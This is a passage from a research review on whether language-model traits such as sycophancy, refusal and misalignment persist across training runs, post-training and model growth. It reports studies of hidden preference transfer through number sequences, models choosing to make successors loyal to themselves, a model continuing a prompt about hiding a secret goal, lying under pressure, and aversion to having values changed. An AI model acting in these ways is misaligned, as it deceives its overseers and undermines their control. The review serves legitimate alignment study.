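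McCann then fitted a rotation *R* for each pair of runs to minimize ‖*BR* − *A*‖, where *A* and *B* contain the two runs' activations on the same text. After this rotation, the same autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations looked random. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is √(2 × 512), or 32.00. If they are random, persona vectors for the same trait in two runs would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, even if both runs represented the trait equally well.

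A high reconstruction score after rotation may show only that two sets of activations have the same overall shape. In a much smaller network that McCann also studied, an autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 even on random noise that had the same averages and correlations as the real activations.

A better test is whether each feature activates on the same tokens in both runs. In Pythia-70m, the correlation averaged 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation, depending on the layer, and 0.25 to 0.44 after. So the rotation recovers a good part of what the runs have in common, but many individual features still don't match.

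McCann also built steering vectors on one run for three concepts: positive or negative sentiment, a choice between names, and large or small numbers. When McCann applied them unchanged to the other runs, they altered the predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original run, measured by KL divergence. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but KL divergence is never negative, so it measures how much the predictions changed, not whether the effect reversed. McCann writes that rotating a vector makes it work in another run, but reports steering results only for unrotated vectors. This is one author's study of very small models, and none of the three concepts is a character trait.

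Some evidence from larger models suggests that a converted vector can work. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports moving steering vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion, using a linear map fitted between the models' output embeddings, the vectors that convert the last activation into a score for each token. In most cases the moved vectors had effects similar to the originals. But models from one family may have more in common than runs with separate seeds.

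Directions also drift within a single run. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m run at one layer. An autoencoder built on one checkpoint scored −0.86 on the other, and 0.73 after a rotation about half as large as those between runs. This fits the low similarity between early and final persona vectors in OLMo-3. An old vector may still push a model in roughly the right direction, as the early OLMo-3 vectors did, but poorly measure how much of the trait the model has.

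### Preferences hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning provides another way to test whether two runs store a preference in the same way. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the teacher's numbers, which contained no reference to cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes said cats.

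Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation assumes that the two models start from the same weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose that acquiring the preference changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs on any text, including numbers, then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how strongly each output depends on each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and Δ is

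Δ · (*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*‖*J*Δ‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore moves the student toward the teacher's weights in general, and the preference can come along. If the student has different starting weights, Δ no longer means the same thing in its network, and the guarantee disappears.

Experiments with unrelated models mostly agree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals by training OLMo and Qwen models on each other's number sequences, and found no transfer in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports weak transfer from a cat-loving Qwen model to a Llama model. After training on a million of the Qwen model's number sequences, the Llama model named the cat in only a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. Another copy of the same Qwen model, trained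 on the same number of sequences, named it in 57 to 80 percent.

Those pairs differ in almost everything, including architecture and data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the possible causes using Pythia models with 160 million weights and DataDecide models with a billion. They gave each teacher a favorite animal and measured how likely each student was to name it after phrases such as "My favorite animal is the". Every student had a control trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table gives the share of students that scored higher than every control, and their typical gain.

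| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| DataDecide: everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 |
| DataDecide: starting weights, but not training data | 37% | 2.1 |
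| DataDecide: training data, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| DataDecide: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer can occur between separate runs, and it reached 61 points in one extreme case where the runs shared nothing. This contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that teacher and student must have the same starting weights. Tang and colleagues also obtained the effect while training all of a model's weights, so it isn't just an artifact of LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training only a small add-on.

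But in both families, the link is far stronger when both members of a pair are the same model. Numbers associated with dogs in one run mostly have little association with dogs in another, even when both runs started from the same weights. In Pythia, sharing the starting weights preserves some of the link, whereas Chang and colleagues saw no effect of shared starting weights on which requests a model refuses. In the DataDecide models, sharing the starting weights gave no clear advantage over sharing the data. Anyone who repeats the Pythia comparison should check the models first, because Tang and colleagues found that the released versions meant to have different starting weights had the same ones, and they had to train their own.

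The advantage of using the same model depends on how the preference is passed on. In another experiment, the student wrote ordinary text and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Preferences then passed between separate runs about as well as within one, probably because the runs share a vocabulary. A raised probability for "bear" means the same thing in all of them, even if their internal directions differ. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from a version of this training, the transfer fell sharply, though some remained between copies of one model.

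They also tested when the ability to pass on a preference through numbers develops. In Pythia-160M models, teachers could already hold a near-perfect preference at early checkpoints, but students from the same checkpoints hardly picked it up. Transfer rose sharply only later, at a point that varied from run to run. Holding a preference, passing it on and acquiring it from another model's data evidently develop on separate schedules, so a single early measurement can't represent all three.

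### Refitting the probe

A developer comparing several runs should therefore extract a new persona vector at each checkpoint of each run, keeping the prompts, layer and judge the same. Before trusting a vector, the developer can check that it steers the run it came from and that a random direction of the same length doesn't. Comparing two vectors extracted from separate halves of the continuations shows how much of the result is noise.

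With a vector for each run, the developer can measure how far the model's ordinary activations lie along it:

reading = (*h* · *v*)/(‖*v*‖ × *μ*)

Dividing by *μ* corrects for some runs having longer activations overall. But a reading of 0.15 in one run and 0.10 in another doesn't prove that the first is more sycophantic, because the same distance along the vector may affect behavior more in one run than in the other. Researchers need to compare the readings with actual behavior in at least some of the runs.

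Fitting a rotation and carrying over one run's vector would take less work, but researchers shouldn't rely on that for character traits until someone has shown that the rotated vectors steer. Refitting also takes little compute. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single GPU, which is far less compute than pretraining even one of the candidates would take.

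## How much of what pretraining set survives post-training?

A developer who picks the best of several base models benefits only if the differences between them survive post-training. One view is that pretraining supplies the characters a model can play, and post-training selects one and refines it. The other is that post-training is strong enough to make assistants alike even when their base models differ.

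### Selecting a character or overriding it

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that post-training selects from characters learned in pretraining. To predict text by and about people, a base model has to learn how a wide range of characters behave, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and its traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

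Some of their evidence is behavioral. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded this answer, so it probably came from the pretraining text. They also cite work on the internals of GPT-4o after narrow fine-tuning made it broadly misaligned. The feature with the most control over the bad behavior also activated on pretraining documents that quote morally questionable characters.

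A strict version of this view treats fine-tuning as evidence about which character the Assistant is. For two characters A and B,

P(A | data)/P(B | data) = P(A)/P(B) × P(data | A)/P(data | B)

The first ratio on the right comes from pretraining and the second from post-training. Suppose one base model gives odds of 3 to 1 that the Assistant is blunt rather than sycophantic, while another gives even odds. If ten training conversations each fit a sycophantic character twice as well as a blunt one, the odds of sycophancy rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The probability of sycophancy is then above 99 percent for both assistants, so the difference between the base models no longer matters. If none of the conversations favors either character, the probabilities of sycophancy stay at 25 and 50 percent.

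The two views may be partly compatible, since post-training could override the base model on traits its data covers and leave the rest unchanged. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version too strong, partly because small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to gain new abilities. But it is still a useful guide to what should survive.

There is also good evidence that post-training can override what pretraining set. In Chang and colleagues' models, replacing the safety data had a larger effect on which requests the models refused than changing the pretraining run did. In Yao and colleagues' tests, models' tendency to give in to a user's objections mostly began with post-training. Marks and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can teach a network to play Go at a superhuman level from random weights, with no human characters to select from. They expect much larger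 post-training to weaken their argument, but they noticed no weakening in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Crossing base models with instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky directly compared the influences of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three seeds per combination, which made 12 models.

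They tested each model for 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists find in people. To test for anchoring, for example, they used two versions of a prompt that asked the model to choose an allocation level for some purpose. In the biased version, they first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74 percent. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, scaled to between −1 and 1.

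Each model's 32 scores form a profile. One way to check whether profiles group by base model or by instruction data is the silhouette score, which for each model is

*s* = (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is its average distance to the models in its own group and *b* its average distance to those in the other group. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means hardly any grouping. The average was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by base model, 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups.

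The biases therefore follow the base model more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is still a low score. On average, two models with the same base were 11 percent closer than two with different bases, while two with the same instruction data were only 4 percent closer than two with different instruction data. The researchers found the same pattern in public fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

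OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training data, so they are much further apart than two runs of the same recipe. The researchers also used LoRA, which may leave more of the base model intact than full fine-tuning does. The public Llama and Mistral versions had full fine-tuning, which partly addresses this concern. But none of the controlled models went through preference optimization or reinforcement learning, the stages most likely to override a base model.

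### Adding and removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models that had the same architecture and differed only in what their pretraining data contained about AI. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first model's data was ordinary web text. For the second, they replaced documents that mention AI, about 9 percent of the total, with other documents from the same collection. For the other two, they added about 1 percent synthetic documents to ordinary web text. These documents showed AI systems facing a high-stakes choice, and the systems chose the harmful action in one model's documents and the acceptable action in the other's.

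All four models had the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference optimization. Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own goals. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action.

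| Pretraining data | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, with the instruction "You are an AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Documents about AI removed | 30.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| Misaligned AI added | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Aligned AI added | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 |

The model pretrained on ordinary text and the one pretrained with synthetic documents about aligned AI differed by 35.5 points before post-training and by 21.7 or 28.6 points after it, depending on the instruction. So 61 to 81 percent of the gap remained. The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, which makes the test rather easy, but on 1,503 other questions with no matching documents, 58 to 87 percent of the gap remained. The rates also barely moved when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on another 730 million tokens of programming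 and multiple-choice questions.

This is strong evidence that a difference between base models can survive post-training. But the safety examples in post-training mostly dealt with misuse, such as requests for toxic content, rather than deception or the pursuit of power. Post-training aimed at those behaviors might have closed more of the gap. The finished 7B versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which weren't trained on the synthetic documents, chose the misaligned action only 17 and 15 percent of the time. Their pretraining data was also different, so it isn't clear which stage of training caused the low rates.

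Other results from the same experiment support the view that post-training overrides what pretraining set. The base model trained on documents about misaligned AI was the worst of the four, yet after post-training it was 8 points better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target that behavior. Timing seems to matter, because the same kind of documents had the opposite effect when they appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the end. That model chose the misaligned action 73.5 percent of the time before post-training and 45.7 percent after it.

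Post-training also removed most of the differences between the models on a multiple-choice test of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four models broadly misaligned, and pretraining on text about aligned AI did not consistently prevent this.

Each row of the table comes from a single pretraining run, because a run cost about $35,000, and the published error margins cover only variation in the wording of the prompts. In Chang and colleagues' smaller models, average refusal rates typically differed by 4.8 points between two runs of the same recipe. Refusal rate is a different measure, but this gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. A gap of 22 points is much larger than that. The 4-point benefit of removing documents about AI, measured after post-training with no extra instruction, could be chance, and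 the 8-point reversal is hard to be sure of without a second run.

### A difference that appears late

Two models can also behave alike after supervised fine-tuning and later behave differently. Lu and colleagues started from one checkpoint of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, taken after 49 billion tokens, and trained six copies on 500 million more tokens each. The copies differed only in the text used for this added training, which was ordinary web text, filtered web text, writing about norms for AI, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

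After identical supervised fine-tuning, the web copy refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2 percent. Both then went through the same preference optimization on 60,000 pairs of answers, which rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. Of the other four copies, only the one trained on educational text ended with a refusal rate close to the safety copy's.

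Reinforcement learning also reduced refusal as a side effect. After supervised fine-tuning, a developer comparing the two models would have had no reason to prefer either. But when Lu and colleagues trained them to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy, though both reached about 59 percent accuracy.

The copy that kept more of its refusals wasn't clearly safer. It also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier for harmful content found at most a weak difference between the copies' answers. In a sycophancy test, the ranking of the copies changed with the scoring method, so the test gives no evidence that the last window affected sycophancy.

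Refusal fell less when the safety text came last. Lu and colleagues trained two further copies on both the safety text and the filtered web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over three sets of requests, refusal fell by 20.9 points in the copy that had the safety text last and by 35.9 points in the copy that had it first.

It also had to be a large enough share of all the training so far. With the same 500 million tokens, the advantage of the safety copy fell as the model's earlier training grew (the first figure differs from the 8.2 points above because it includes test requests that overlap with the safety text):

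| Tokens before the last window | Window as a share of earlier training | Refusal saved by safety text, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

The middle figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds, but shrinking the window instead gave the same pattern. At 49 billion tokens, a 5-million-token window had almost no effect. The result is therefore a warning about what post-training tests can miss, not an easy way to make a fully trained model keep its refusals.

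Preference optimization was also the stage that most affected persona vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built vectors from early checkpoints of the OLMo-3 base model by contrasting text with and without a trait, then used them to steer the assistant after each stage of its post-training. The vectors still worked on the finished assistant, so post-training had not replaced those directions with new ones. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the vector for impoliteness. Preference optimization weakened the vectors for evil and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning weakened them only a little further.

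The researchers conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only changes how strongly it is expressed. But that strength is what matters to a developer choosing between runs, and a vector that still steers the model after post-training doesn't show which of two base models will produce the more sycophantic assistant.

### Answers that survive rewording

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, looked for a sign that tells inherited behavior from behavior that post-training added. They studied arbitrary preferences, such as which butterfly a model names when someone asks for a random one. For each of 4,442 such questions, they asked the model directly 30 times and then posed the same choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The depth of a bias is

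*π* = *DR* × *FR*,

where *DR* is the share of direct answers that give the model's favorite and *FR* is the share of reworded questions that produce the same favorite. The fine-tuned OLMo-3 model named the monarch every time when asked directly and in 93 percent of the situations, so *π* is 0.93. Asked for a random number, it answered 42 in 73 percent of direct attempts but only 13 percent of the reworded ones, and *π* is about 0.10. Vo and colleagues call a bias deep if *DR* is above 0.65 and *π* above 0.40, and shallow if only *DR* passes its threshold.

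They then followed OLMo-3 through its training. The figures are percentages of the 4,442 questions.

| Stage | Deep biases | Shallow biases |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 10.8 | 25.0 |
| After all post-training | 12.6 | 38.9 |

Post-training added many shallow biases and few deep ones. The fine-tuned model and the base model had the same favorite for 20.7 percent of the shallowest biases and 62.3 percent of the deepest.

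This fits the selection view, but a deep bias may simply reflect how obvious an answer is. The monarch is perhaps the best-known butterfly in English, and a model built from a different base might well name it too. To show that the preference came from this base model, Vo and colleagues would have had to fine-tune another base model the same way.

They also report that deep biases are harder to remove, because further fine-tuning on varied answers lowered the deep share by 4.5 points and the shallow share by 10.3. But both shares fell by about 41 percent of their starting values, so the evidence that deep biases resist retraining is weak. Deep biases do seem to resist prompting, since the other method, rewriting the standing instruction, reduced the deep share by 15 percent and the shallow share by 23 percent.

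### New data is not a new seed

Almost all these experiments changed the pretraining data or compared different base models. Chang and colleagues' study is the exception. It found clear differences in refusal between pretraining runs even after post-training, while two post-trainings of the same run correlated at 0.984. Chance differences in refusal can therefore survive post-training, at least in small models. Nobody has shown that chance differences between runs exist for honesty or sycophancy.

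The data experiments are a poor guide to how large such a difference would be. Tice and colleagues added about five billion tokens written to change one kind of behavior, whereas a new seed doesn't add or remove any data.

Lu and colleagues' result on order does little to close that gap. A new seed reshuffles the data and so changes which documents come last, but it barely changes the mix. If 1 percent of all documents concern safety and the last window holds 500,000 documents, the window will contain about 5,000 safety documents, with a standard deviation of 70. No shuffled run would end on safety text alone, as Lu and colleagues' safety copy did, and even ending that way had almost no effect in a long pretraining run. Chang and colleagues also found no sign that runs with the same data order are more alike in which requests they refuse.

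It is also unclear whether a developer could see the surviving difference in the base model. The effect of the aligned AI documents was visible before post-training. But Lu and colleagues' copies looked the same even after supervised fine-tuning, and Chang and colleagues could not reliably predict a run's refusals from measurements of its base model. If differences between seeds are mostly hidden like this, a developer could not find the best assistant by ranking the base models by their traits.

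Reinforcement learning could change the answer again. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Tice and colleagues included it, and Lu and colleagues used only a short period of it, on arithmetic. Current assistants get far more reinforcement learning than that.

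## Does the same recipe give the same traits at a larger size?

Even if a small model's advantage survives post-training, the developer still wants it in a larger model, and size alone may change the trait. The natural comparison is a large model trained from new random weights with the same recipe. If such models are already less sycophantic than small ones, a large model grown from a small one could score well even if none of the small model's advantage carried over.

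No recipe stays the same as a model gets bigger, because developers usually adjust settings such as the learning rate and often the amount of training text. Most studies of size also let the data and post-training vary, because they compare models that companies have released, usually with one run of each.

### Early results

In the first results on truthfulness, larger models did worse. On *TruthfulQA*, a 2021 test of popular misconceptions, the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only that you smash a mirror.

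The paper distinguishes two sources of false answers. One is a failure to learn. For example, a model that has not learned multiplication gives wrong products, and a larger model should make fewer such mistakes. The other is pretraining itself, which rewards a model for predicting what people write. People often write that broken mirrors bring bad luck, and a larger model is better at imitating such false claims.

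The test also favored small models because it counted uninformative answers as truthful and because the researchers had dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly. Dropping those questions doesn't easily explain why larger models also scored lower in other model families.

Sycophancy seemed to grow with size too. Perez and colleagues (2022) found this in Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion weights. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM models on questions without a correct answer, such as political ones. Agreement with the user's stated views rose by 19.8 percent when model size increased from 8 to 62 billion weights, and by another 10.0 percent from 62 to 540 billion.

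Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which answer fits the user's opinion. In that case, the small models scored lower because they lacked this ability, not because they were more independent.

### Did the trends hold?

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *The MASK Benchmark* that the truthfulness trend has reversed, with newer models doing better on TruthfulQA as they get larger. They argue that such tests mostly measure knowledge, so they built one that measures lying. It first gives the model a reason to misstate a fact, for example in a press statement. It then asks about the same fact neutrally, several times, to establish what the model "believes". The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts this belief.

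Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but to score lower on honesty (−0.60). A larger model can score lower without being more prone to lie, because the score is one minus the share of all examples on which the model lied, and a model can't lie without a consistent belief. Suppose a small model has a belief on 50 percent of the examples and lies on 40 percent of those. It lies on 20 percent overall and scores 80 percent. A larger model that has a belief on 90 percent of the examples and lies at the same rate scores 64 percent. The correlations also combine models from several companies with different recipes, so they can't show what size does within one recipe.

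Recent evidence mostly suggests that sycophancy about facts falls as models get larger, the opposite of the early results. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open models about 42,000 questions with a single correct answer, with and without a user's opinion. They measured sycophancy as the share of initially correct answers that became wrong when the user suggested a wrong one. This share fell with size, mostly between 1 and 10 billion weights, and then leveled off. Every model showed some sycophancy, and larger models were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user suggested another wrong answer.

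Knowledge probably explains part of this. The models abandoned a correct answer 43 percent of the time on the hardest geography questions, compared with 11 percent on the easiest, and more questions are easy for a larger model. Knowledge doesn't help with questions of political opinion, which have no correct answer, so the PaLM result could still hold for them.

Other tests disagree about the direction:

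- *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found that sycophancy fell steeply with size in small models that interpret images (a correlation of −0.96).
- *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) found that most models of this type became more sycophantic as they grew.
- In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 adopted a wrong hint on 8 of 100 hard mathematics problems and the much weaker GPT-3.5 on none. The paper's explanation is that it takes ability to construct an argument for a wrong number. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 was sycophantic 24 to 32 percent of the time.
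- *SyPS* (2026) measured how strongly social cues in a prompt affect sycophancy. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, was the least sensitive, but models with 7 to 14 billion differed widely from each other.

A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that the effect of size depends on the setting, and warns that model family and preference data may confound it. Chance can also produce differences between models of different sizes. If sycophancy varies between runs as much as refusal did in Chang and colleagues' models, a gap of a few points between one small and one large model is weak evidence that size matters.

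### Larger models give steadier answers

Size also affects how consistently a model answers. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) tested this with a framework called PERSIST, using over 2 million responses from 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion weights. The models used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate 71 statements about themselves from two questionnaires, one on the Big Five traits and one on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

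In the main experiment, the researchers asked the same questions in 250 random orders, always at temperature zero, and calculated the standard deviation of each model's ratings of each statement. The standard deviation fell as models got larger (*p* < 0.001), but it was still above 0.3 even for models with more than 400 billion weights. A model has a standard deviation of 0.3 if it rates a statement 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the rest.

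Larger models also described themselves as more agreeable and conscientious and less narcissistic, often beyond the usual human range. Tosato and colleagues point out that this could explain some of the added stability, because a model's answers can't vary much if it gives nearly every flattering statement a 5.

Larger models weren't steadier in every respect. For the four models with at least 50 billion weights, rewording the statements caused more variation than reordering them. Keeping the earlier questions in the conversation made these four models more consistent but the 19 smaller ones much less consistent. Four models from two developers are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of the recipe.

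PERSIST shows that the same questionnaire can give much noisier results at one model size than at another, so a developer who compares a small model with its enlarged version needs to repeat the test in many orders and wordings at both sizes. It doesn't show that larger models behave more consistently, because the models' answers are self-descriptions, which predict behavior poorly.

### Do preferences become more coherent and more alike?

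If larger models all converged on the same preferences, an unusual trait in a small model would probably not last. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported something close to that convergence. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders because models often favor whichever option comes first.

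They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favors it. Since answers vary, the utility of an outcome *x* is a normal distribution with average *μ*ₓ and variance *σ*ₓ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)/√(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* 84 percent of the time.

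The formula predicted larger models' choices better, which means their preferences were more coherent. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, fell below 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas random choices would produce 25 percent. The utilities of different models also became more alike with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping pretraining data. Larger models were also more averse to coercive power and to having their values changed.

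Some of the growing similarity could come from a drop in noise, which lowers measured correlations. If larger models answer more consistently, they would look more alike even if their underlying preferences were no closer.

Critics have mainly questioned what the choices mean. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones, but *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that such differences between countries largely disappear when the model can give a neutral answer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) reproduced the coherent rankings in seven models. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges preferred text written for a favored outcome to text written for a disfavored one 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than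 chance. Urging the model to do well raised its win rate to 76.8 percent.

The link with scale is also in dispute. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) rewrote each of 100 outcomes in seven versions, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The smallest GPT-5.4 model passed this test in 25.3 percent of cases, the middle one in 54.1 percent and the largest in 41.3 percent. Letting the models reason first raised these figures to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 percent. The test is strict, since one small reversal among the seven versions counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent. A distilled model has a different recipe from the larger one,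 so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing a model's deployment context moved outcomes up or down the ranking by an average of 17.4 percent in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, compared with 12.0 percent in one with 8 billion.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) avoided one weakness of the original method by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more coherent preferences. For tasks from different industries, models tended to agree more with others of similar capability. If weaker models differed only in making noisier choices, two weak models would agree least of all, so the preferences themselves probably change as models become more capable. A small model may therefore be a poor guide to what a large one prefers, even if both have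 coherent preferences.

### Transferring a method and transferring a trait

Developers often test alignment techniques on small models before using them on large ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well techniques found this way work on larger models for ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and social bias. AI agents searched for training methods that reduced each problem in a model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The researchers then applied one of the best methods for each problem to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In all ten cases, the method reduced the problem in the larger model too.

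The method carried over to the larger model, but none of the small model's weights did. For sycophancy, nearly all the proposed methods trained a model on non-sycophantic answers that it had generated itself, so a larger model would learn from its own answers.

Suppose that small models A and B come from the same recipe, and that A gives in to users 20 percent of the time and B 30 percent. The trait transfers if a large model built from A gives in less often than one built from B, whereas a method transfers if it makes a large model give in less often than it did before. A large model trained from new random weights isn't built from either small model, so it can't inherit A's lower rate.

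Training methods don't always transfer between model sizes either. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models to ignore the user's opinion when judging whether a statement is true. Afterward, the larger models rejected false sums almost every time, even when the user endorsed them. The 8-billion-weight model agreed with every false sum, perhaps because it couldn't tell which training statements were true. A developer who tried the method only on that model would probably have concluded that it doesn't work.

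The Anthropic result extends only to 4.7 times the size of the largest starting model, or about 33 billion weights. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### What size can change after a perfect copy

If a developer enlarges a small model so that the new one gives exactly the same outputs, every trait score initially stays the same. But the developer enlarged the model so that it could learn more, and further training can change its traits.

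Even if the recipe is copied carefully, a larger model may learn misconceptions that the small model never did, or learn why they are wrong. Firmer knowledge makes it harder for a user to talk the model out of a correct answer, but also gives it more beliefs to misstate under pressure. Greater ability helps it predict what the user wants to hear. The same post-training may also affect it differently, as it did the PaLM models.

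To separate inherited traits from the effect of size, the developer has to compare each model with others of the same size. Suppose small models from one recipe give in to users 30 percent of the time on average, and the developer enlarges one that gives in only 24 percent of the time. Large models trained from scratch average 20 percent. If the enlarged model also gives in 20 percent of the time, it does so less often than the original but has kept none of the original's 6-point advantage over models of its size. At 17 percent it has kept half of that advantage, and at 14 percent it has kept all of it.

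The average at each size must come from several runs, because otherwise chance could account for a 6-point difference. At the large size, that means training several models from scratch, so researchers will probably have to run this test at modest sizes first.

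## How is a small model grown into a larger one?

Researchers developed model growth to save compute. A small model takes less compute per training step, so a developer can train one first and enlarge it partway through, instead of training a large model from random weights. Researchers therefore judge growth methods by loss and benchmark scores, not by traits. A developer who wants to keep a trait also needs to know whether the enlarged model initially gives exactly the same outputs as the small one. Growth is function-preserving if *F*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*, where *f* is the small model and *F* is the enlarged one.

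Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. A developer can make the model deeper by adding layers, or wider by adding neurons, adding attention heads or widening the residual stream.

### Copying neurons

Net2Net, which Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens published in 2015, widens a layer by copying neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by incoming weights, applies a simple function such as ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), and passes the result on through outgoing weights. Take a network with one neuron:

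*y* = 3 · ReLU(2*x*)

For *x* = 1 the output is 6. Net2Net copies the neuron and splits the outgoing weight equally between the two copies:

*y* = 1.5 · ReLU(2*x*) + 1.5 · ReLU(2*x*)

The output is still 6, and it matches the original for every other *x* too. *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule. Every copy keeps the original's incoming weights, and the original's outgoing weights are divided equally among the copies.

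The trouble starts when training resumes. Write each neuron as *a* · ReLU(*bx*), and let *e* be the rate at which the loss changes as *y* rises. When *bx* is positive, the gradients are

∂*L*/∂*a* = *e* · *bx* and ∂*L*/∂*b* = *e* · *ax*.

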